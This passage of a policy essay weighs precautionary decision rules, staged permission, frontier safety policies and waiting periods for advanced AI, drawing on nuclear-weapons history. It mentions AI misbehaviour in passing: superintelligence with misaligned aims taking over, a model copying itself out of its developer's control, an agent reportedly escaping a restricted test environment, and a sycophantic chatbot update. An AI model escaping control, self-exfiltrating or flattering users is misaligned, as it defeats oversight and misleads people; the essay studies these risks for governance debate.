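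The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that people should use maximin only under conditions he took from John Rawls, the political philosopher. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
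- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions well, and Gardiner thought climate change did too. In an earlier article, Gardiner (2004) noted that some of the predicted outcomes were catastrophic and that nobody knew the probability of an abrupt change in climate. The second condition was the hardest to satisfy. To argue that climate change met it, he relied on estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 percent of world production. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that, at this cost, Americans' income would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

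Even when a case seems to call for precaution, the cautious option can be unclear. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate may save it, may be unnecessary, or may fail, and will in any case hurt land animals that drink the water. Let the death of the lake count as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The worst result is −17 if the chemical is added and −12 if nothing is done, so maximin requires leaving the lake alone.

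A different rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best achievable in the same circumstances. Adding the chemical can turn out at most 5 worse than the alternative, but doing nothing can turn out 7 worse, so the rule favors adding it. Hansson thought maximin gave the truly precautionary answer. Others preferred the regret rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and disputes Gardiner's claim to have found the principle behind people's intuitions. It instead proposes a few practices from navigation, which it argues fit those intuitions better and can't be ranked from weak to strong.

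### The value of waiting

Maximin does not account for the possibility of learning more before deciding. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better evidence. In *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that option value matters even to people who are not averse to risk.

In a made-up example, a new technology yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods and has a 10 percent chance of being hazardous. In the first case, a hazardous technology does irreversible harm of 200 as soon as people deploy it. In the second case, it does harm of 20 in each period of use, and people can stop using it after the first period.

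| Case | Deploy now | Wait one period and learn the truth | Wait one period and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm of 200 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Harm of 20 per period, and use can stop | 17 | 9 | 8 |

In the first case, deploying at once brings 20 in benefits and an expected loss of 20 (10 percent of 200), for a net value of 0. If people wait and learn whether the technology is safe, they give up the first period's benefit but deploy only if it is safe, so they expect 90 percent of 10, or 9. If they wait and learn nothing, deploying in the second period would bring 10 in benefits and an expected loss of 20, so they do better never to deploy, which is worth 0. The option value is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, which is 9.

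In the second case, people who deploy at once receive 10 in the first period, less an expected loss of 2. They also find out whether the technology is hazardous and can expect another 9 in the second period, for a total of 17, which makes waiting a mistake. In this example, waiting is the better choice only if the harm is irreversible and people learn something by waiting.

Being able to stop using a technology is not enough if it does too much damage first. Suppose a technology, if hazardous, would do 150 units of irreversible harm in the first period, after which people could stop using it. Deploying it now is worth 4. Waiting is worth 9 if research can reveal the hazard in the meantime, but 0 if only use can reveal it. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if research can reveal the hazard.

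Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Precaution can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient while a regulator delays a medicine. Option value therefore favours restriction only if the losses from deploying too early are larger or harder to repair than the losses from deploying too late.

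These calculations treat a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 as equally important, which some people will reject when the loss is a catastrophe. The German philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people should give more heed to prophecies of doom than of bliss but, as Turner and Hartzell note, he didn't say how much more. Buchak (2019) offers a way to specify the amount in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. On her theory, a person may reasonably give extra weight to worse outcomes, provided that better outcomes still count for something.

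One of her illustrative weightings squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so the table's 90 percent chance that the technology is safe would count as only 81 percent. In the irreversible case, the value of deploying now falls from 0 to −18, so a cautious person would refuse even if waiting taught nothing. In the reversible case, the value of deploying now falls from 17 to 14.3 and that of waiting to learn falls from 9 to 8.1, so the same person would still deploy. A person following maximin would wait in both cases, because waiting can never end in a loss.

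Buchak adds that when people choose for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She had in mind future victims of climate change, but the rule would also cover anyone AI developers put at risk without asking. She also shows that different attitudes to risk matter most when a gamble happens only once, since luck tends to even out over many repetitions. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the debate about AI and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

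### Two economic models of AI adoption

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached opposite conclusions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled a technology that raises productivity across the economy but may cause a disaster. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a disaster is possible. If one happens, it damages the industries that have adopted the technology, and some of them can't go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the new technology is safe.

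The best policy in this model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later, starting in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. Firms left to themselves adopt too fast because they would bear only part of the damage from a disaster. If that damage would be large and would grow with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster should, surprisingly, be adopted more slowly, because faster improvement increases the potential damage as well as the benefits.

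In the model, evidence accumulates as time passes, however many firms are using the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If regulators learn about harms only from real use, delaying adoption delays the evidence. Gans found that this generally favours faster adoption, so that harms surface sooner and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it.

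The two models generalize the example with 150 of harm, and each seems right about part of AI. Users exposed the flattery of the 2025 ChatGPT update within days, after tests had missed it, which is the kind of learning Gans describes. But researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model will help someone attack a computer network, without releasing it to the public. Gans's argument also depends on people being able to act on what they learn, so it is little help with a harm that leaves nobody able to respond.

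### The case for restricting advanced AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that last point in *Existential Risks* (2002), long before anyone had built a capable AI model. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His list included badly programmed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom argued that societies had learned to handle fires, car accidents and epidemics through repeated experience, but couldn't handle existential risks this way because nobody would remain to learn from the error. People would have to foresee such threats and pay for prevention before any example had occurred.

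He suggested that governments try to slow harmful technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. He didn't conclude that governments should ban every dangerous technology, and he doubted that they could stop one with large commercial value.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, reached a much stricter conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted, because training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and argue that nobody can choose precisely what it will end up pursuing. They compare training to evolution. Because sugar supplied energy, natural selection favoured human ancestors who sought it out, but their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system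 to end up with aims just as far from what its developers rewarded. They argue that it would have no reason to keep people alive and would be able to defeat them.

They support the claim that developers would fail with analogies from engineering:

- Engineers can test a space probe on the ground, but they can't retrieve it once it is in space, where the conditions differ from those of the tests. Many probes have failed despite careful work.
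- In a nuclear reactor, the reaction can feed on itself and outrun its operators, and only a narrow margin separates useful power from an explosion.
- In computer security, an attacker searches for the rare case that the designers overlooked, so a system that works almost all the time may still be unsafe.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would combine all these difficulties, and that engineers understand it far less well than they understand probes or reactors. They want governments to stop its development by treaty. The analogies are good evidence that some kinds of engineering leave little room for correction, but weaker evidence that AI is one of them. That depends on whether people could recover from the first dangerous failure.

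Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably end in disaster. Someone who agreed with them would need no special principle for uncertain cases, so their argument is not really precautionary in the sense of Rio or Wingspread. The precautionary argument is more modest, requiring only that the danger be credible, that nobody can estimate it well, and that the harm be impossible to repair.

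The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, fits this modest argument better. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, and politicians and religious leaders from the left and right.

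The statement follows Wingspread closely in putting the burden of proof on developers and requiring public consent. But its remedy is much narrower than a general halt to AI, because people could still use existing models and build specialised ones, for example to discover drugs. That makes it easier to satisfy Gardiner's second condition, that people care relatively little about the gains they give up, and Steel's requirement to choose the least burdensome precaution that works.

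### Objections to restricting advanced AI

Some critics argue that people would be giving up a lot. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". The harm from delay should be weighed, but Andreessen, like supporters of the strong innovation principle, treats it as though nothing could outweigh it. His argument is also strongest against restrictions on medical uses of AI, most of which the October statement would not restrict.

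Others accept that AI could be catastrophic but find the argument for near-certain disaster weak. In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that an AI system whose aims differ somewhat from its developers' intentions would not necessarily kill everybody. He also thought the comparison with evolution misleading, because developers can test a model in many situations, look inside it and retrain it, and evolution did none of this deliberately. In *Asterisk* magazine the same year, Clara Collier argued that the book's conclusion depends on a sudden leap in capability that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. If progress is gradual, developers may be able to learn from systems that are dangerous but not yet unbeatable.

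These criticisms weaken the claim that disaster is nearly certain much more than they weaken the case for precaution. MacAskill himself regards catastrophe from AI as a serious possibility. Someone who put the chance at 5 percent would have to reject the book's title but could still sign the October statement.

The statement has its own problems. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it too vague to turn into policy. A law would have to define superintelligence in terms an inspector could check before anyone had built it, but developers don't know in advance exactly what a larger model will be able to do. A cautious regulator would have to set the limit well below the point of danger, which would forbid some harmless systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to keeping powerful AI in few hands also applies, because one leak or defiant developer could undo the restriction.

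Manson's objection also applies here, in a more serious form than the wager. A worldwide prohibition would need an authority strong enough to enforce it, and that authority could become dangerous. If the prohibition bound only careful developers, it could give the lead to careless ones. These risks are plausible, not merely possible, so a defender of the ban has to argue that they are less likely than a catastrophe from superintelligence, or easier to recover from.

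Finally, the statement does not specify what research would produce the scientific consensus it asks for. During a prohibition, scientists could study weaker models, improve methods for inspecting them and test safeguards, which would give the waiting option value. But if the decisive evidence can come only from superintelligent systems, the prohibition would have no natural end, and its supporters would have to defend it as a permanent ban.

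## The argument for permission in stages

A ban that lasts until scientists agree that a technology is safe can end only if new evidence appears, and much of the best evidence comes from use. Supporters of staged permission want to collect that evidence while little is at stake, by starting with a few users or a weak version of the technology. The developer bears the burden of proof, as in the Wingspread statement, but can meet it one step at a time.

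### How small trials reduce harm

Suppose a product harms 1 user in 1,000 and nobody knows it yet. The chance that a trial of n people shows at least one case is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People exposed | Chance of at least one case | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 1,000 |

A firm that released the product to a million people straight away would harm about 1,000 of them. Suppose the firm instead tries it on 100 people, then on 3,000, and abandons it if either trial harms anyone. The chance that both trials miss the hazard is only 4.5 percent, and the expected number of people harmed falls to about 48. Nearly all of that expected harm comes from full releases after both trials have missed the hazard.

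A trial that finds no harm does not prove that a product is safe. A harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 has only a 26 percent chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000, yet a release to a million people would harm about 100. The table's figures also hold only if doctors can recognise cases caused by the product. If the product gives 1 in 1,000 users an illness that 1 percent of people would get anyway, the firm should expect 33 cases among 3,000 users instead of 30, and chance alone often produces a bigger difference than that. The firm would need a trial of more than 100,000 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting the increase, even if it accepted a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

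Small trials help most when only use can reveal the hazard. In the earlier example, a technology yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods and has a 10 percent chance of doing 200 units of irreversible harm. If research can't reveal the hazard, neither deploying nor waiting is worth more than 0. A first-period trial on 1 percent of users, with benefit and harm reduced in proportion, would bring a benefit of 0.1 and an expected harm of 0.2, for a net loss of 0.1. If the trial reveals whether the technology is safe, people can avoid deploying a harmful one, and the 90 percent chance that it is safe adds an expected 9 in the second period, so the whole plan is worth 8.9.

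### What small trials miss

That result depends on the harm shrinking along with the trial. If a single use can cause all 200 units of harm, the expected loss from the trial is 20 and the plan is worth −10.9, so people would do better never to start. A model that could copy itself out of its developer's control might be such a case, because one copy would be enough to cause the full harm.

Some hazards appear only when a large share of the population uses a technology. If one investor lets an AI agent sell shares whenever prices drop, prices barely move, but if half of all investors use the same agent, their sales push prices down and trigger more sales. A trial with 3,000 small investors wouldn't reveal this problem, and one with 30,000 probably wouldn't either.

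Some dangers appear only above a certain level of capability, so trials of a weaker model give little warning of them. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time completes the attack less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Testers who had seen only the first model might reasonably conclude that AI could not carry out such attacks.

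Permission for AI therefore needs to be staged by the capability of models as well as by the number of users. The first users may be the developer's own staff, who can use a new model for AI research before its public release. A rule that covers only public release takes effect too late for hazards that arise inside the company, so several recent proposals also cover training or internal use.

### Frontier safety policies

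The main form of staged permission in AI so far is the frontier safety policy, in which a developer sets out its if-then commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a policy specifies how the developer will test for a dangerous capability, what result counts as crossing the threshold, and what the developer must then do.

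In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a template policy for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the policy names standard sets of test questions to check for this.

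Governments have started to require such policies. Under the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models define tiers of risk before putting a model on the market. At least one tier must lie beyond what current models can do, and developers estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far, so that authorities can plan. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a policy and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law. Zhang and colleagues want China to do the same, since its existing rules mostly concern content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe.

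Developers still make most of the decisions under SB 53. According to Zhang and colleagues, the law requires a developer to explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will add when a model passes each threshold. The developer sets the thresholds itself, so it can satisfy the law with an undemanding policy as easily as with a strict one.

Developers can also revise their policies. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic became stricter in autumn 2026, when it decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. Some revision is necessary, because nobody could have set every threshold correctly years in advance. But a company that can rewrite the test it has to pass can decide how much it has to prove.

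### Licences and adaptive regulation

Under licensing, a developer may not go ahead until an outside authority agrees. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed something close to this for the most advanced AI. Their *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and of decisions to deploy them, although OpenAI did not yet know how to design that oversight. According to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*, they opposed requiring licences or audits for anything below superintelligence, so that innovation could continue. But a licensing authority would then get its first practice on the systems where mistakes matter most.

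China already has something like a licence. Since 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers matters such as "core socialist values", discrimination and reliability. This system shows that a government can check models before release across a large industry. It provides much less evidence about whether officials could judge a model's potential for catastrophe, which is harder to test.

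*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation by default, with rules regularly reviewed and updated. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also favour this approach. For technologies that might have extreme effects, good or bad, the paper recommends that regulators first specify those effects and then use scenarios to plan for them before any occur.

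This division makes sense because small trials miss some harms. Periodic review works well for harms that show up in small numbers first, but someone has to imagine a sudden catastrophe in advance. Although scenarios help regulators decide what to look for, regulators still have to choose how much evidence to demand before the next step.

The paper also warns about "reactive" risks, in which firms or users respond to a rule by evading or opposing it. For example, an AI developer might split one large advance into many small ones so that no single model counts as a new step. The paper recommends that regulators prepare to cope with the harm from such reactions as well as try to prevent it.

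### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI developers separately proposed limits on their own industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes their two principles in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports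 that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start, since people who can't monitor a model can't check most of its other safeguards.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words,

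perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. (In practice models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) A model that gives every correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no developer could go below.

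OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should use the score to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors where the company stands.

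One weakness of a limit on perplexity is that post-training can make a model more capable without changing its pre-training perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models that reason at length before answering improved on a general index of capability, at a fixed perplexity, 52 percent as fast as the best such models did (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, particularly once a limit gives developers a reason to put all their effort into post-training.

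Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that did not. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI described the proposal as a starting point for shared standards, which is a fair reply to the complaint that it did not specify the first limit. The lack of an enforcer is a bigger problem, because if limits are supposed to loosen as safety improves, somebody has to decide whether safety has improved, and developers have a commercial interest in the answer.

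### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's delays

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed five principles for legislation. Amodei still considered a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he believed developers could build it safely.

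Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes most of the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The five principles are:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a public release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
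- Outside evaluators would work in the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching improvements in safety and security.

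The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Developers have used AI for small parts of this work for years, so a ban on all AI assistance would forbid much that is harmless. A waiting period applies to the model rather than to the task, so no one has to decide which kinds of assistance to ban.

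Amodei would keep the tools of iterative correction alongside the new rules. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the legislation.

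Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. According to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company can still use the model for safety and security work, and Amodei calls its measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company needs the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. The delay is closer to staged permission than the 14-day wait is, because Anthropic set a standard, found that it did not yet meet it, and postponed the next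 step. Lotz reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

### Are the waits long enough?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considered the 14-day wait almost worthless. He supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during them.

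Lifland also estimated the effect of the waits, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Lifland's figures are medians and assume that developers apply the wait the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
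|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | about 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Lifland expects the six-week delay in pretraining to postpone dangerous capabilities by even less, a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two sets of figures agree partly because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his figures are. Still, only a very large error would turn four months into the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

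Amodei responds to such criticism partly by saying that these are first steps. He argues that six weeks is a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, agrees that the 14-day version is useful practice.

The length of a waiting period matters less if the next step depends on what testers find. A wait that ends after 14 days regardless of the test results only postpones the risk. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) describes a stricter design. The developer would file a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. This wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems in more capable models take longer to find. An auditor could allow early use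 of one named version to deal with an emergency. The basic rule is still a number of days, but annawang notes that lawmakers could instead make the wait last until the developer meets some condition.

Setting conditions for permission also creates problems. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block dangerous models, but expects constant disputes about which models are dangerous because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which an inspector can measure without judging whether a model is safe. This limit is easier to enforce, but it slows harmless and dangerous research alike. It is also less like permission in stages, because a developer would gain nothing by having excellent evidence of safety.

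Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, questions the premise behind permission in stages. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that this will continue. If he is right, a developer could pass every early stage honestly and still be unprepared for a later one.

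### The burden on competition and newcomers

A developer that delays on its own may fall behind its competitors. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't lose out. Häggström finds this reasoning unacceptable in Anthropic's case. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

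Staged rules may also protect the companies that propose them. Audits, evaluators and better security cost a small company a larger share of its income than a big one, and Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself. The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and annawang would exempt all models below a fixed level of capability. Either exemption would spare most start-ups, though a newcomer that caught up with the leaders would face the full cost at once. Anthropic's 14-day wait would help newcomers, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a follower under the same rule could use its new model immediately.

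In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) objects to slowing down at all, arguing that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, that a pause would end that momentum, and that restarting would be hard. People might then never get superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This argument is stronger against a long pause than against waits of a few weeks. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors withdraw at the first sign of delay.

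The objection about China is harder to answer. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a four-month delay would use up between a third and two thirds of it if Chinese developers did not slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and because the American models and methods they could steal would be less advanced. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

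## Can the first serious failure be survived? Nuclear weapons and advanced AI

Trials, licences and waiting periods help only if people can still respond when a step goes wrong. Nuclear weapons are the best-documented technology for which it was sometimes unclear whether people could. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) looks to nuclear weapons for lessons about AI partly because their makers knew early on that their work might change the world.

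### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, when American physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller worried that its heat might make light nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took his calculations to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. They concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk igniting it.

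Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the rate at which fusion heats the air with the rate at which hot electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that practically every close collision at high energy caused a reaction, and that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic of the likely ones. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6 to 1, a little above 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to use up more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material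 to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, and the first bomb contained only about six kilograms.

They left open a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some less simple way than they had modelled. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor, they called further work "highly desirable".

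The 1946 report also doesn't show exactly what the physicists knew before the first test in July 1945, although their reasoning then was probably similar. Teller wrote that October that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. The physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood settled the matter in 1979, when they found that even the oceans could burn only if they held 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

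Physicists could use calculation instead of trial and error here because they understood the forces involved. They could assume the worst at each step and still find a margin of safety.

### Castle Bravo

Teller's colleagues at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first bomb, later got a different calculation badly wrong when they predicted the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States detonated it on 1 March 1954 in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15.

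Of the lithium in the fuel, 40 percent was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the safety of particle colliders, the designers' model left out the reactions of lithium-7. On the usual account, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, so material the designers had treated as nearly inert became fuel. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the US government was still keeping the exact cause of the miscalculation secret. Castle Romeo, another test in the series, yielded about three times the predicted amount because of the same assumption.

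Bravo's fallout made many Marshall Islanders seriously ill. The authorities evacuated 236 of them, but took two days to clear the worst-hit atoll. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, a history for the US Defense Department, reject both the popular claim that the huge yield surprised everyone and the claim that it caused the fallout. Before the test, the designers had estimated the largest yield they thought possible as well as the most likely one, and the actual 15 megatons was within the upper limit. The task force used that limit to decide how to protect people, and the most likely yield to decide how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved their crews.

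Misjudging the fallout was a separate mistake. At a briefing the night before the test, officers discussed the inhabited atoll of Rongelap by name and decided that the winds in that direction were too slow to carry fallout there. But the fallout came from the top of the cloud, which spread so widely that Rongelap would have received some even at the predicted yield. The safety margin protected people against the error the scientists had allowed for, but not against fallout reaching Rongelap, which they had dismissed.

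Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used Bravo to make a general point about calculations of this kind. A proof that something is safe may itself contain a mistake, so

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

Suppose physicists calculate that a test has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. If one in 1,000 such calculations is seriously flawed, and the test would have a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the world if this one were, the real risk is about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Once a calculated risk is very small, checking the argument for errors reduces the danger more than refining the number does.

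The ignition calculation was less exposed to this problem than the Bravo prediction, because its writers deliberately overestimated the danger, while the Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield accurately. But even a deliberate overestimate can leave out a process nobody has thought of, as the 1946 report admitted.

### Two near misses

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each fell out. Three years earlier the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk that such weapons would explode accidentally negligible, because four separate controls had to operate first.

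*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a government review of what happened to the bomb that came closest to exploding. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that only the crew were supposed to remove. This armed a generator, which supplied power as the bomb fell. The pressure switches, parachute, timer and batteries then worked in their normal order, and on impact another switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not explode because the crew had not turned a final switch in the cockpit from "safe" to "armed". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety, said in an internal film that switches of this kind had operated by accident some 30 times in other incidents.

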